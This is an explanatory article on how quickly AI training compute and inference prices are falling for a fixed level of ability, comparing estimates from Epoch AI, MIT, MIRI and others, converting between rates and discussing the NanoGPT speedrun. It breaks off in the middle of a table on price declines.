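# AI efficiency gains, competitive racing and the predictability of AI progress

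## What does it mean to say that AI is getting more efficient and advancing faster?

AI progress is the change over time in what artificial intelligence systems can do and in what they cost to build and run. Both have changed quickly since the late 2010s. People often claim that AI development tends toward ever greater efficiency and speed, that competition between developers drives this trend, and that the trend is regular enough to project. Most of the terms in that claim have technical meanings, and people who argue about it are often measuring different things.

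### Training, inference and compute

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or a piece of work, and it happens every time someone uses the model, whereas training happens more or less once.

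Training and inference both use compute, the arithmetic that computer chips perform. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to make it. For the largest models, that total had probably passed 10²⁶ (a one followed by 26 zeros) by 2025. Inference takes far less compute per answer, but the amount varies widely. A "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can use many times the compute of a model that answers straight away.

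Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a model gets from a given amount of compute, apart from any change in hardware. OpenAI used an early version of the idea when it tracked how little compute later researchers needed to train a network that matched the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The word "algorithmic" is slightly unfortunate, because better training data may also contribute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that much of the gain may come from such data, and Ho prefers the term "software progress".

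Ho explains the gain with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis, ability on the vertical axis, and a line showing what today's methods achieve. A better method shifts the line to the left, so the same ability needs less compute and the same compute produces more ability. Effective compute captures both effects in one number, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. For example, a developer might train a model on 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods that need a fifth of the compute that base-year methods needed for the same result. The model's effective compute is then 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed.

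A single efficiency multiplier is accurate only if a better method helps small and large training runs equally, and Ho doubts that it does. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, also complicates the measurement. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a huge efficiency gain for anyone who wants a model about as good as the teacher. But someone had to train the teacher first, and distillation does not let a developer with the same budget build a better model than the teacher.

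### Measuring ability

Researchers mostly measure ability by scoring models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Once the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer measures further improvement. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Researchers then write a harder test, but as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so nobody can join them into a long trend line.

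Researchers commonly get around this in two ways. The first is to combine results from many benchmarks statistically. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, on a single numerical scale that includes even models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, is a combined score of this kind. The second is to measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure for software and research tasks.

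These scores don't directly measure how useful a model is at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a trial of six models, including the top two on Epoch's own index, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one today. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access.

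### Three quantities that people run together

"AI is getting more efficient" usually means that a fixed level of ability takes fewer resources to reach. Researchers pick a level, such as a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, and track the least training compute or the lowest inference price needed to reach it at each date. This is catch-up progress, because an earlier model already had the ability.

"AI is advancing" usually means that the best model is becoming more capable. That can happen without any gain in efficiency if developers spend more on compute. The best model's ability can also stay the same while the cost of lower levels of ability keeps falling.

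Speed can also mean how soon a second developer matches the first model to reach some level. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Efficiency gains help followers, especially when methods leak or a follower can distil from the leader. Ho cites both to explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 model within months and with less training compute. The lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. A rival 7 points behind on some scale is six months behind if the leader gains 14 points a year, but fourteen months behind if the leader gains only 6.

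The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall while the cost of training the best models rises. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in early 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, roughly a 725-fold drop. The cost of training a frontier language model, however, has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch research reported in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At that rate, training costs grow about 6.5-fold in eighteen months.

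The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. A developer could match last year's score for very little money, but developers at the frontier put the savings, and a good deal of new money, into models that score higher. Company accounts also suggest that frontier spending is rising, though less clearly. Epoch AI's figures show that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training new models, so they do not show the cost of one frontier model.

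### Converting one rate into another

Studies report their findings in different units, which makes it hard to see how far they agree. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months. To convert a halving time into a yearly factor, we raise 2 to the power of 12 divided by the number of months. Here the power is 12/8, or 1.5, so the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

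In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by about 47% a quarter. Each fall applies to the price left after the previous quarter, so the four can't simply be added, which would give an impossible yearly fall of 188%. A price of 100 drops to 53 after one quarter, then to 28, 15 and about 8, which is roughly a 13-fold fall in a year.

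The halving time in months is 12 times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor, so a 13-fold yearly gain means a halving time of 3.2 months. Some writers count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 60.

| Factor per year | Halving time | Fall per quarter | Orders of magnitude per year |
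|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 24 months | 8% | 0.15 |
| 2.8 | 8 months | 23% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 6 months | 29% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 44% | 1.00 |
| 13 | 3.2 months | 47% | 1.11 |
| 60 | 2 months | 64% | 1.76 |

Percentages make large differences in the rate of price decline look smaller. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached ability falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the price would fall 75-fold at the first rate and 4.7-fold at the second, although the first percentage is only about twice the second.

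Error ranges also widen when halving times are converted to yearly factors. The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a halving time of 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.5-fold to 64-fold, a much wider uncertainty than "8 months" alone suggests.

Efficiency estimates can be converted to the same unit and still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares an 8-month halving, a guess of 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3-fold a year from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). As halving times, these are 8, 6 and 7½ months. The similarity between the first and last is not independent confirmation, because the first concerns the compute needed for training and the last concerns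 the compute needed for inference, and the two could easily have fallen at different rates.

### Logarithmic scales and the meaning of "acceleration"

Quantities that multiply every year soon become hard to show on a chart with a linear scale. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could complete tasks that take a human programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, could complete tasks that take around three hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, calculates this as a 5,400-fold range. If a chart placed GPT-5 at 30 centimetres, GPT-2 would be about a twentieth of a millimetre above zero, and most of the models in between would be hard to tell apart from it.

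A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal distances to equal factors. The distance from one minute to two minutes is the same as the distance from one hour to two hours. Growth by a constant factor then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Costs that fall by a constant factor also appear as a straight line, but one that slopes down.

Researchers who study these trends use "acceleration" to mean that the growth rate itself goes up, so that the doubling time shortens and the line on the logarithmic chart gets steeper. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, which covers anything that grows by larger and larger amounts, including every steady doubling. By the researchers' definition, a price that falls 13-fold every year is falling extremely fast, but the fall is not accelerating.

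The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis because Ho treats its points as comparable to the logarithm of a time horizon, so a steady gain in points already corresponds to task length multiplying at a steady rate. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If that difference holds up, it is acceleration in the strict sense.

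### The claim in three parts

With the terms in place, the claim that AI is driven toward ever greater efficiency and speed, on a course that can be projected, comes apart into three:

1. Efficiency and ability keep rising.
2. Competition between developers drives the rise.
3. Observers can predict its course.

Part 1 requires at least two measurements, the cost of existing abilities and the ability of the best model, because the cost could keep falling long after the best model stopped improving. Showing that AI is advancing faster also requires measuring whether the rate of improvement is increasing.

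Part 2 is a causal claim, and a steep trend line is no evidence for it, because cheaper chips, larger budgets and AI's own help with research could all produce the same line. Prices are especially hard to interpret. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Part of a fall in price may therefore reflect a thinner profit margin rather than a more efficient model. Gundlach and colleagues try to isolate efficiency gains by looking only at open-weight models, which many companies can host and sell, and then dividing the price decline by the fall in hardware prices.

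Part 3 does not depend on part 2, because a trend can stay steady for decades while people disagree about its cause, and a well-understood cause can still produce erratic results. Part 3 does depend on what the forecaster is trying to predict. Second Thoughts gives the example of someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013, who could have made a fair estimate of the 2015 scores but could not have predicted from them that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

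## How fast is the compute needed to train a given ability falling?

*The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper on government control of advanced AI, notes that estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The difference matters for any rule that applies to training runs above a set number of FLOP, because that threshold has to fall as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later, reaching the same ability would take about 10²⁴ FLOP at a 3-fold yearly gain, but only about 3 × 10²¹ at a 60-fold gain, which would be within reach of far more developers.

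### The historical baseline

Most later work extends or disputes the 8-month halving time in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their co-authors gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. Their analysis used the 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, for which they had a test score, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text.

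The score is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower is better. The researchers started from a 2022 scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data.

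The formula has no place for time, so it gives a 2014 model and a 2022 model the same loss if their size and training data match. The researchers therefore let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. With the fitted values filled in for one of the Wikipedia collections, and the terms rearranged for readability, their equation is:

L = 2.49 × e^(−0.004t) × (N/N₀)^(−0.068) + 2.16 × e^(−0.036t) × (D/D₀)^(−0.040)

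N₀ and D₀ are fixed reference sizes, and t is the number of years since a reference date. E is omitted because it could not be estimated precisely from the data, and including it hardly changes the halving time.

Doubling the parameters shrinks the first term by about 4.6%, and doubling the training text shrinks the second by about 2.7%. A year of better methods, with size and data unchanged, shrinks the first term by only 0.4% but the second by 3.5%. Roughly nine months of progress therefore has the same effect as doubling the training text, while matching a doubling of the parameters would take almost twelve years. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the 1.30 doublings a year through data and 0.08 through parameters add up to 1.38, or one doubling every 8.7 months. When the researchers refitted the equation to many random resamples of the models, the median doubling time was 8.4 months,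 with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a yearly gain of about 2.7-fold, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The 1.5-fold to 64-fold range in the previous section comes from a later recalculation with updated data.

The estimate of total progress is much more certain than the estimates of its two parts, progress attributed to parameters and progress attributed to data. Neither part's time term differs reliably from zero on its own. When the model is refitted, a higher estimate for parameters comes with a lower one for data, so the total stays fairly steady while the split varies. The method also can't show whether developers found better text or made better use of the text they had.

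The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten best gave a combined median halving time of 7.8 months. They also tried a simpler method, picking an older model and tracking how little compute later models needed to match it. The choice of reference model alone made a 2.5-fold difference to the result, with halving times of 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM.

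The figure for image recognition is similar. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises an analysis by Ege Erdil and Besiroglu of about a hundred models tested on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4 to 25 months.

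The language-model trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods were worth about 22,000 times more compute. The researchers were wary of this number because no pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near that large, and because they suspected that some inventions help large training runs much more than small ones. Their equation cannot represent that difference, because it applies the same yearly improvement at every scale.

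### Why the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models, swapped out one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) and the methods for representing word order and for keeping the model's internal numbers in a manageable range.

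Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the baseline, an older kind of network, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the model for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unaccounted for.

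Those tests used about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards. The researchers then trained the old design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), and the new one, the Transformer, at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can draw directly on any earlier token in its input. Over the range they tested, the modern Transformer's efficiency advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target loss got lower.

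Their fitted curves allow a worked example. After subtracting the unavoidable loss, they found:

LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style Transformer: loss = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

C is training compute in FLOP. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so each increase in compute helps it more. To find how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer, we set the two losses equal and solve. The answer is roughly C^0.328 divided by 13,000, where C is the compute that went into the Transformer:

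| Compute used for the Transformer | Extra compute an LSTM would need |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 62-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | about 1,300-fold |

Suppose that a field adopts the Transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP and then invents nothing else, while its compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the historical pace that Gundlach and colleagues use. After six and a half years, it trains at 10²² FLOP. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM has risen from 62-fold to 1,300-fold, or about 59% a year, even though its efficiency relative to the first Transformer has not changed. A hobbyist who still trains at 10¹⁶ FLOP gets the same 14-fold gain over the LSTM as at the start.

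The paper makes the same point with a series of modern mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of an ordinary modern Transformer.

The paper's total gain is 3,360-fold at the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributes a factor of 3.7. Developers had followed a 2020 rule, named after its lead author Jared Kaplan, that put too much compute into model size, a mistake that wasted more compute in larger models. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 corrected it. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to compare their shares is by logarithms, which attribute 88% of the total gain to the Transformer and Chinchilla changes.

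The 3,360-fold total works out at 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, reasonably close to the baseline of 2.7-fold or 2.8-fold. But the total is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the Transformer curve across several orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference in steepness between the Transformer and LSTM curves were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better LSTM settings, which few people have searched for at scale, could also narrow the difference.

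Still, the finding that the gain grows with scale is better supported than the total, because it appears within the range the experiments covered. The paper may even understate this growth, since it assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2-fold advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which that advantage grows with compute. One put it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

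The 8-month figure is therefore a fair description of what developers gained if they kept increasing their budgets, but a poor one of gains at a fixed budget and a worse one of how often researchers found something new.

### Newer and faster estimates

The baseline data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Two studies from late 2025 use benchmark scores instead of loss, which lets them include newer models and some of the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

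*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a single ability scale and assumes that ability depends on training compute like this:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k measures how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so comparing them with older models does not show how much each contributed. The researchers therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average k was 0.168.

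With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. The estimate was 9 times when they tracked the models with the best methods for their time instead of those with the highest ability.

The estimate depends heavily on k, which differs between the Llama families. The first two families give gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold because its k is lower, which means that compute explains less of the improvement and methods must explain more. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which the LSTM experiments call into question.

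MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, published the highest of the prominent estimates in December 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, measured catch-up progress directly. He divided a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis into levels. For each level, he drew a line through the points for models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level.

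The slopes varied widely, from a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year at one level to a 2-fold fall at another, which had only two models on its line. The average, weighted by Scher's own judgement of each level's reliability, was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a rate in this region. Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year.

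One reader objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Both reputedly made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. If a wasteful model is the first to reach some level, an ordinary competitor that matches it later will look like a breakthrough in efficiency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, but nobody believes that the field improved that much in a week.

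Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from roughly 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought this was a large shift for two data points and preferred the median. The median seems the better choice, since the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights and a few extreme slopes. Other problems affect both figures. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models raise their scores by using more compute at inference, which is not counted as training compute.

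Scher's overall estimate was a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, which was lower than the headline figure. It was also closer to the critic's view than their argument suggested. When asked how far the compute needed for one particular score would fall by September 2026, the critic forecast about 13-fold.

### What should count as a better algorithm?

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of how Epoch measured it, as the LSTM example illustrates. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer with well-chosen settings, have raised compute efficiency less than 10-fold in total since 2018, or around 30% a year.

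Byrnes puts other kinds of progress in separate categories, such as engineering that gets more out of a particular set of chips. This can save a lot of money, but the gains are limited because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an outsider would see only a company with more chips that uses them as well as before. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates the 4-fold yearly gain that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested.

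As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a drop of roughly 600-fold, or a halving every nine months. Byrnes's rough breakdown of the saving is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better training text, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from engineering. The individual factors are guesses, but they show how a drop that appears to strongly support the baseline could owe little to new algorithms.

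In Epoch AI's February 2026 guide, Ho returns to the question and accepts much of this. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have broadly similar designs, yet a 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Scale-dependent inventions could explain part of that, but they don't easily explain the year before the guide appeared, when models improved a good deal without much growth in training compute. Better data, including training text written by stronger models, fits that period more easily.

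Ho also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the original study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which they plainly did not. Correcting for this could show that the true growth rate was up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate, or substantially faster.

Ho's best guess is nevertheless above the baseline, at 10-fold a year with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is partly because it covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, which the baseline left out. Public data are also scarcest for those stages. A simpler comparison gives a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a general-knowledge test.

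### A race in which each gain can be traced

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every new record comes with its code, so outsiders can see how the model was trained. With a company's model, they usually have to guess.

According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. An announcement reposted by Backlist (2026), a link-sharing site, put the record at 77.34 seconds (1.29 minutes) in June 2026. Nearly all of the improvement comes from doing less arithmetic. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that better use of the chips accounts for only about a 1.1-fold speedup.

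Few of the steps were breakthroughs. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain to changes it rates as shallow or moderate. One of these, adopting a newly released software library, gave a 30% speedup. By origin, techniques taken directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold gain, adapted techniques gave 3-fold, and ideas that contestants invented for the race gave 1.6-fold. The best-known invention is the optimiser Muon, which the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted.

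*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record time fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025, stalled until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Gains have also become expensive for such a small model. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of labour.

Even with this much detail, the yearly rate depends on the start date we choose. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. But the early contestants mostly adopted techniques that other researchers had developed since GPT-2 came out in 2019, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6-fold a year. The race holds training data fixed, and adding a rough allowance for better data raises the estimate to 2.2-fold a year.

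The lower figure is almost the same as one from the LSTM experiments. An earlier version of the LSTM paper implied a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.58-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Forethought spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a halving time of 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. The match with the speedrun is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both methods cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.9-fold and the speedrun implies 6.8-fold.

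The speedrun's gains are about the same or slightly smaller for a model twelve times larger, whereas the Transformer's gains grew with scale. Some of the tricks probably work only at the size contestants tuned them for. The contest also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. It is good evidence that many small improvements add up, but weak evidence about the total gain for frontier models.

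### Why the estimates differ by an order of magnitude

The lowest rates count only changes to the learning method, at a small or fixed amount of compute. Rates are higher in studies that track the frontier, because they also count the extra gains that older inventions give at larger compute budgets. They are higher still when progress is measured by benchmark scores, because developers can raise scores with better-targeted data, distillation and reasoning training that may do little for next-token loss. Catch-up studies give the highest rates because they include gains from all these sources and track whichever model reached a given level with the least compute.

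The high estimates also cover more recent years, so part of the difference could be a real acceleration. These comparisons can't establish that, because the studies differ in both their methods and the years they cover. Of these studies, only the original language-model study tested for acceleration directly. It compared rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017.

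The catch-up rates are the relevant ones for a regulator with a compute threshold, even though they are noisy, because an ability is just as dangerous whether a developer reached it by invention or by distillation. The lower rates are more useful for estimating how far methods alone could take a developer with a fixed supply of chips.

| Source | Gain per year | What it measures | Why it comes out high or low |
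|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | about 1.3-fold | Core learning methods since 2018, beyond the Transformer | Leaves out data, chip-specific engineering and the largest single invention |
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold; 2.2-fold with better data | NanoGPT speedrun, spread over 2019–2026 | Small model, fixed loss target, no later training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Known inventions relative to an LSTM, 2012–2023 | Includes gains that appear only as compute grows; relies on long extrapolation |
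| Epoch AI (image models) | about 2.5-fold | Compute for a fixed ImageNet score | Different field, older models |
| Epoch AI (language models) | about 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | Credits the effects of scale to the passage of time |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Training compute for a fixed benchmark-based ability | Includes some later training; depends on three Llama families |
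| Epoch AI (2026 guide) | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Ho's best guess for all training | Adds reasoning and other later training; a judgement, not a fit |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold; best guess 20-fold (2 to 200) | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | Counts distillation and tuning to benchmarks; sensitive to unusual models |

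## How fast is the price of using a given ability falling, and does total spending fall with it?

The price of using a model depends on the cost of inference for each answer and the seller's profit margin, so cheaper training does not automatically lower it.

### Counting the cost of an answer

AI companies usually charge by the million tokens, and those prices have fallen sharply. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a fall from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024 for models at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That is a drop of more than 280-fold.

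Token prices became a worse guide to the cost of a task once reasoning models arrived, because two models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same question. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on twelve kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but its total bill was 38% higher, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens.

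Epoch AI's study of the "price of thought", which Roodman wrote with Luke Emberson, therefore tracks the cost of reaching a score, counting both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, lists its five benchmarks: a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, the first three tiers of the harder FrontierMath problem set, GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles, and puzzles based on mystery games. The data for all five start in 2023. For each score and date, the researchers looked for the cheapest model that could reach that score, as if following a customer who switches as soon as a cheaper model appears.

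Prices fell by an average of 47% a quarter overall, or 13-fold a year. They fell more slowly for the games, at 39–43% a quarter (7-fold to 10-fold a year), and faster for mathematics, at 50–52% a quarter (16-fold to 19-fold a year).

In the study's GPQA Diamond example, the price fell much faster than that, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, a rate of at least 80-fold a year. The 75% in the example measures how far a model gets from guessing to a perfect score. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing gets 25% right, and three-quarters of the way from there to a perfect score is 81.25% correct.

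Prices also fall unevenly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of FrontierMath results changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A company that had budgeted for a steady fall of 47% a quarter would have been wrong for most of that time.

The price also falls more slowly the longer ago a score was first reached, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later. If the pace eases steadily between those two points, the price drops about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early. The slowdown appears in only three of the five benchmarks. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first seller can briefly charge a premium, but the study did not test this explanation.

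### Faster than electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing

The researchers also compared AI with four older technologies. Pplware gives the yearly rates:

| Technology | Period | Fall in price per year | Years to match one year of AI's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 1 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | about 4 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | about 6 |
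| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | about 18 |
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | about 54 |

When Epoch reports that AI is getting cheaper "four times faster" than DNA sequencing, it is referring to the last column. A price that falls 1.84-fold a year falls about 11-fold in four years and 13-fold after a few more months.

The ranking is probably right because the gaps are so large, but the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. AI has three years of good data, with rougher evidence back to 2021, while the other series run for decades and include slow stretches. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, before the recent boom in solar power. A kilowatt-hour is also much the same product from one decade to the next, whereas "AI at a fixed score" is a mixture of services,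 and Epoch's researchers acknowledge that the comparison mixes different kinds of price. The price of DNA sequencing has still fallen further in total, by around two-million-fold over 24 years, compared with something like 370,000-fold for AI if the 13-fold annual rate held for five years.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, covers a shorter period, April 2024 to November 2025, and tries to explain the fall as well as measure it. The researchers recovered old token prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted an equation of this form:

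log(price) = a + b × score + c × t

Here the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time in years, and the score is on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The constant c gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. If c is −1.67, prices fall by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. In the main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a cost-conscious customer would have no reason to buy it.

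They then repeated the analysis with only open-weight models, because competition between hosts should keep those models' prices close to cost. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices gives the gain in algorithmic efficiency, defined broadly to include better data and distillation. The difference between the fall in prices across all models and the fall for open-weight models roughly measures how much margins shrank.

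| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
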